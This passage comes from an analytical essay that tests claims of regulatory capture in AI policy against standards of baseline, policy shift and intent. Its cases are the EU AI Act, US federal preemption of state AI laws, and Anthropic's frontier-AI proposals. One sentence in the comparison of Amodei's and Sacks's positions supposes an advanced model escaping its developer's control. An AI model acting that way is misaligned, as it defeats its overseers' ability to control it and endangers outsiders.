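The researchers used 25 of the articles to validate their categories, drawing them at random from 100 that team members had collected while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, chosen to surround international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. To find these, the researchers searched Google News, which returned more than 24,000 results. They kept only Reuters articles, because an analysis of news sources rated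 Reuters highly for reliability, and only headlines containing at least one term from a list that included "regulat," "policy," "antitrust" and the names of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. They then selected the relevant headlines by hand and sampled from those.

How the researchers chose the articles strongly affected what they found. They assembled one set because it concerned capture and took the other from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in the first set but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. For the revolving door, the figures were 24 percent and 5 percent. All 11 articles in which the researchers found no capture mechanism came from Reuters. The combined totals therefore don't describe the news in general or AI policy.

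Two researchers coded each article independently. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label that one of them still thought the evidence did not support. Some of the disagreements were simple oversights, which discussion can correct. But with so little initial agreement, another pair of coders using the same list might well reach different totals.

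The most frequent categories were influence over discourse and elusion of the law. Elusion of the law covers companies that disregard existing laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition, or interpret them in contentious ways. This conduct may be harmful, but it is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if industry also gets the law changed or persuades officials not to enforce it. Some of the labels also require a coder to decide who is right about the law. In two cases involving copyright and privacy, the company publicly maintained that it had acted lawfully, and one coder labeled this a misinterpretation of the law, though a court might have agreed with the company.

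In 49 articles, Birhane and colleagues also found arguments that, in their view, companies and officials use to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest. A company may make these arguments to escape a rule that the public needs, or because the rule is wasteful. The researchers did not assess the rules themselves, so their coding does not show which objections were sound and which were pretexts.

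Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers and the public should treat capture by the AI industry as an "emergency." Yet they write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and cannot establish causal effects on regulatory outcomes. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with these limits if it is supposed to follow from the 249 instances. Other evidence might justify alarm, such as the campaign groups' investigations they cite, but those investigations would also have to meet the three standards.

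News reports can document actions, such as a meeting or an official's move to a company, and changes in a government's position. A researcher who followed one rule through several years of coverage might find evidence of a policy shift and of what companies did to obtain it. Birhane and colleagues sampled articles instead of following rules, so their counts point to industry actions worth investigating but do not connect them to any change in policy. They also do not defend an account of the public interest by which to judge the policies in the articles.

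### Public comments and hearings

Federal agencies in the United States usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule, which gives researchers a written record of what companies told the agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI, which included both proposed rules and requests for information. Its aim was to test for information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume and complexity of the technical information they submit.

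They found little support for the idea that comments alone work this way. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments of equal length from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Commenters in all these groups often cited their own work, but 38 commenters, including universities, civil society groups and companies, made about 55 percent of these self-citations.

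Citation counts are an imperfect measure of information advantage. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing, and a regulator may rely on the description because nobody else has the data. Businesses also submit comments through trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses commenting on their own.

Tran and colleagues do not link comments to changes in rules. Many of the proceedings had not produced a regulation, so there was no outcome to test, and the data do not record which policies each comment supported. The study therefore cannot establish a policy shift or industry's part in one. But comments could help meet the standard of intent and action, because they are dated statements of what a firm asked an agency to do. A researcher could compare those requests with the proposed and final versions of a rule. Showing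 that the agency had mentioned a company's comment would not be enough. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Legislative hearings also record what people say in public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach coded short passages to identify the dominant shared understandings of AI, focusing on those that drew on familiar visions of technological progress or on industry's framing of the public interest. Such analysis bears on cultural capture because it can show that senators and executives describe AI in the same terms, though not that the senators learned those terms from the executives or would have legislated differently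 without them.

### Why interviews are still needed

Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence on AI policy is private and much of the contact is informal. Their interviewees described private meetings, social events and dinners that stretched the legal limits on gifts. Press coverage is a poor substitute for interviews. Lobbying appeared in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles that Birhane and colleagues coded, but advocacy came up in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews. The interviewees' accounts are supported by a count that Wei and colleagues cite, which found that industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023.

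Anonymity helps people speak freely about such contacts, but it prevents readers from checking what they say. Future interviews would be more useful for diagnosing capture if researchers asked about a single decision and spoke to people on every side of it, including the companies. An official might remember what the agency had planned before the companies intervened, which is evidence about what would have happened without the lobbying. A lobbyist might explain what the company wanted and why. Either could misremember or have reasons to slant their account, so researchers would need to compare these recollections with drafts and correspondence from the time.

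## What the documents show in particular cases

Historians have used records of this kind to re-examine two decisions that critics long blamed on capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed the refusal to established stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had tried to put improper pressure on the commission, as Moss and Carpenter report in their closing chapter. They found that every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. The stations did benefit, but the commission would have had good reason to decide the same way even if it had never heard from them.

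The Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore tracts to oil companies and also policed their drilling, is a harder case because some of its staff did misbehave. Carpenter and Moss cite press reports that the agency's inspectors and officials were "cavorting with industry managers" while it ignored the risk of a catastrophic spill. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, a Wall Street Journal columnist called the agency a rubber stamp for BP. Christopher Carrigan found that industry did influence the agency, but that voters and elected legislators also pushed it toward energy production and gave it potentially conflicting goals. The misconduct was wrong whatever Congress wanted, but to blame it for the agency's leniency, a critic would have to show that the agency was more lenient than its political instructions alone would have made it.

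### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by use, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators disagreed about how to treat general-purpose models, which a customer can put to almost any use. The successive texts record how their positions changed:

| Date | Text | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal | No separate duties |
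| December 2022 | Position of the Council (national governments) | High-risk requirements, to be adapted in a later measure |
| June 2023 | Position of the European Parliament | Risk assessment, data controls and registration for all "foundation models" |
| June 2024 | Adopted law | Documentation and copyright duties for most; testing, risk reduction and incident reporting for the most powerful |

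The adopted law looks stricter than the Commission's proposal, but a comparison with Parliament's text suggests that many developers escaped a duty to assess risks. The law imposes this duty only for models with "systemic risk," which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The strongest argument for Parliament's version is that a developer can test a model once, before thousands of businesses build products on it, but the strongest objection is that rules on particular uses place the burden where harm occurs and spare small developers whose models pose little danger.

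The adopted law cannot serve as the baseline for this period, because any successful lobbying would already be part of it.

There is good evidence that companies tried to influence the text of the EU's AI Act. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk by itself. Time magazine published the paper the following June. Parliament's final text omitted earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, but it added separate duties for foundation models, so OpenAI got at most part of what it wanted. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against strict rules, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. The three governments also wanted Europe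 to have AI companies that could compete with American ones, an industrial policy that their voters could judge. The adopted law kept binding duties, so the governments did not get their way on the main point.

For later changes, the adopted law is a much better baseline, because Parliament and the Council had both approved its requirements and deadlines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses as part of a "simplification" package. Rules due in August 2026 would be delayed by up to 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by up to a year, to August 2028. The Commission also proposed ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and dropping a registration requirement for some systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. It did not propose suspending the main duties on general-purpose models,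 which had applied since August 2025. The proposal moved the Commission's position toward industry, but any shift in the law has to be measured from the text that Parliament and the Council adopt.

The sequence of events before the proposal is the best evidence of influence in any of the three AI cases. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission replied publicly that there would be no pause. Four months later it proposed a pause for high-risk uses, though shorter than the companies had requested.

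Another possible explanation for the delay is that the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The Commission tied the new dates to the completion of those standards. Several governments had also asked for a delay, as had Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose competitiveness report the Commission had adopted as a guide. Late standards could justify postponing the rules, but they do not explain why companies should no longer have to train their staff. A defender of the Commission would have to point to its general policy of reducing paperwork, which it applied to many other laws, to justify that change. The Commission's internal correspondence between July and November 2025 would help separate these explanations, especially if it showed when officials first learned that the standards would be late. The public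 documents alone support the claim that industry sought the delay and probably contributed to it, but not that industry caused most of it.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In the United States, state legislatures have passed most of the laws aimed specifically at AI. Republican leaders have tried since 2025 to override, or preempt, these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again that November.

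Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

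The strongest baseline in favor of override is a single national standard. Developers sell the same model in every state, and complying with fifty sets of rules could raise costs without making anyone safer. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues for the opposing baseline, that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity, if not a moral duty, to protect their citizens. The choice between these baselines depends largely on whether federal rules would replace the state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state protections without adding federal ones, so it is much harder to defend as a national standard. If the public interest is measured by what democratic majorities decide, the Senate's 99–1 vote also counts against the moratorium. But that vote was on one provision, and some senators who rejected a ten-year moratorium might have accepted a shorter one with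 federal rules attached.

Federal law has changed little so far. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted nothing to override state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law unless Congress acts.

Colorado offers the clearest evidence of a change. Its legislature passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it, as did the Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026 that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Compared with the 2024 act, the new law is a shift toward industry, and it followed xAI's lawsuit. But Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, and Colorado legislators postponed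 it in August 2025, months before the president's order. A researcher would need the drafts and negotiating records to find out whether the lawsuits changed the replacement's content or only its timing.

Companies certainly asked for federal override of state laws. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for developers who voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favored a national approach. Because the fund was aimed at the November 2026 elections, it could have influenced the December 2025 order only through the prospect of future help or opposition, which is difficult to document. The industry was also divided.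 *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that he publicly fought the 2025 moratorium.

The best alternative explanation is that elected officials were carrying out their own program. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the ground that it hindered innovation, and Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, two months before OpenAI's submission. Republican legislators kept pursuing preemption after it was defeated. As Gordon and Hafer found for mine safety, a change of political leadership can move policy toward business without industry dictating it. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was leading AI policy at the White House when Trump signed his own order. Sacks's position gave AI investors unusual access, though it does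 not show whether he persuaded the president or was hired because they already agreed.

The new Congress may help to distinguish these explanations. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, already has sponsors from both parties, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June 2026 discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would leave many other state laws alone, including protections for minors. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one.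 If the override weakens once Democrats take control, that would support the political explanation. If a Democratic Congress passed a broad override on terms that companies had requested, that would strengthen the case for industry influence.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei outlined a law for developers of the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also wants a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI, and wants the government to have power over the pace of development. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block a model's training or release.

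Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies build and test their models, and that commercial competition pushes them to be less careful. He wants Congress to make a slowdown compulsory because a voluntary one binds only those who agree to it. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture." He objected that large laboratories can absorb the rules' fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

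Each man has a reasonable baseline. If an advanced model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, most of the victims would be outsiders, and independent testing could justify a considerable loss of competition. But competition protects the public from high prices and from a few companies controlling a powerful technology, so a rule that excludes newcomers without making anyone safer would do harm. Sacks is right that a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $10 million bill is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 10 percent for one that takes in $100 million.

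Whether small companies would bear that cost depends on whom the law covers. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), an earlier Anthropic draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU AI Act, and Sacks warned in October that it would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. A rough calculation supports his concern. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach the threshold. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. But a business that customizes an existing model does far less computing and would be exempt unless the law also counted the original developer's computing. Legislators could therefore meet much of Sacks's objection by raising the threshold and excluding customized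 models, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

The intent to change policy is easy to prove, since Amodei published it. There is also evidence of private action. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said that some offices had requested the text, that he had not read it, and that his staff had gone beyond their task. Supplying legislative text is an attempt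 to influence the law, although a request from Congress makes the contact look more ordinary.

Safety critics thought Anthropic's draft too weak, which complicates Sacks's accusation. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns. This criticism describes an attempt at corrosive capture, while Sacks alleges an attempt to create entry barriers. A company could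 try both by supporting rules that burden its competitors and weakening rules that could stop its own products.

Anthropic's public positions have varied as well. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company wanted state rules to survive unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals. The October draft would have overridden several state laws on frontier AI. After the criticism, Cimino said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Critics can read the October draft as what the company really wanted and the November essay as a retreat. It is equally possible that the essay reflects Amodei's own view and that the draft was a compromise his staff thought Congress might pass. We cannot tell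 from the published documents which reading is right.

Evidence about motive is mixed too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, so a slower race might have preserved its lead. Anthropic's shares also rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). But this is another inference from benefit, and investors could have had other reasons to buy. Anthropic has also accepted some delays to its own work. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and imposed a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one. The wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to require, which is consistent with wanting to burden competitors, but also with fearing that Anthropic would fall behind if it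 slowed down alone. This collective action problem is the best alternative to capture as an explanation of the proposals, and it would also explain why the heads of rival laboratories have called for shared limits.

Nobody can yet show a policy shift. VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Anthropic's access to Congress does not guarantee success either. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. Sacks's charge is therefore a prediction about what the law would do. He may be right, but a proposal that Congress has not adopted cannot be an instance of capture.

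The existing documents would make it easier to diagnose capture later. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, before the leak, so researchers can compare its wording with Anthropic's draft and whatever Congress passes. Dropping the licensing of evaluators, or adopting the draft's unusual rule that courts should not defer to the Commerce Department, would move the bill toward terms the company had put in writing. To test Sacks's claim, researchers would look for a coverage threshold that included small developers, evidence that Anthropic had sought it, and a cheaper rule that would have protected the public equally well.

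### The three cases compared

| Case | Public-interest baseline | Policy shift | Intent and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Contested for 2022–23; the adopted law is a strong baseline for later changes | Mixed in 2022–23; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delays of up to 16 months and fewer duties | Well documented requests, followed by a reversal of the Commission's position; late standards and government pressure may explain much of it |
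| Federal override of state AI laws | Contested; override is harder to defend without federal rules to replace state laws | No federal statute; Colorado weakened its law | Well documented requests from some companies; elected officials' own program may explain the federal actions |
| Amodei's proposals | Contested; depends on the size of the danger and on which developers the law covers | None | Open advocacy and a privately circulated draft; no effect on policy yet |
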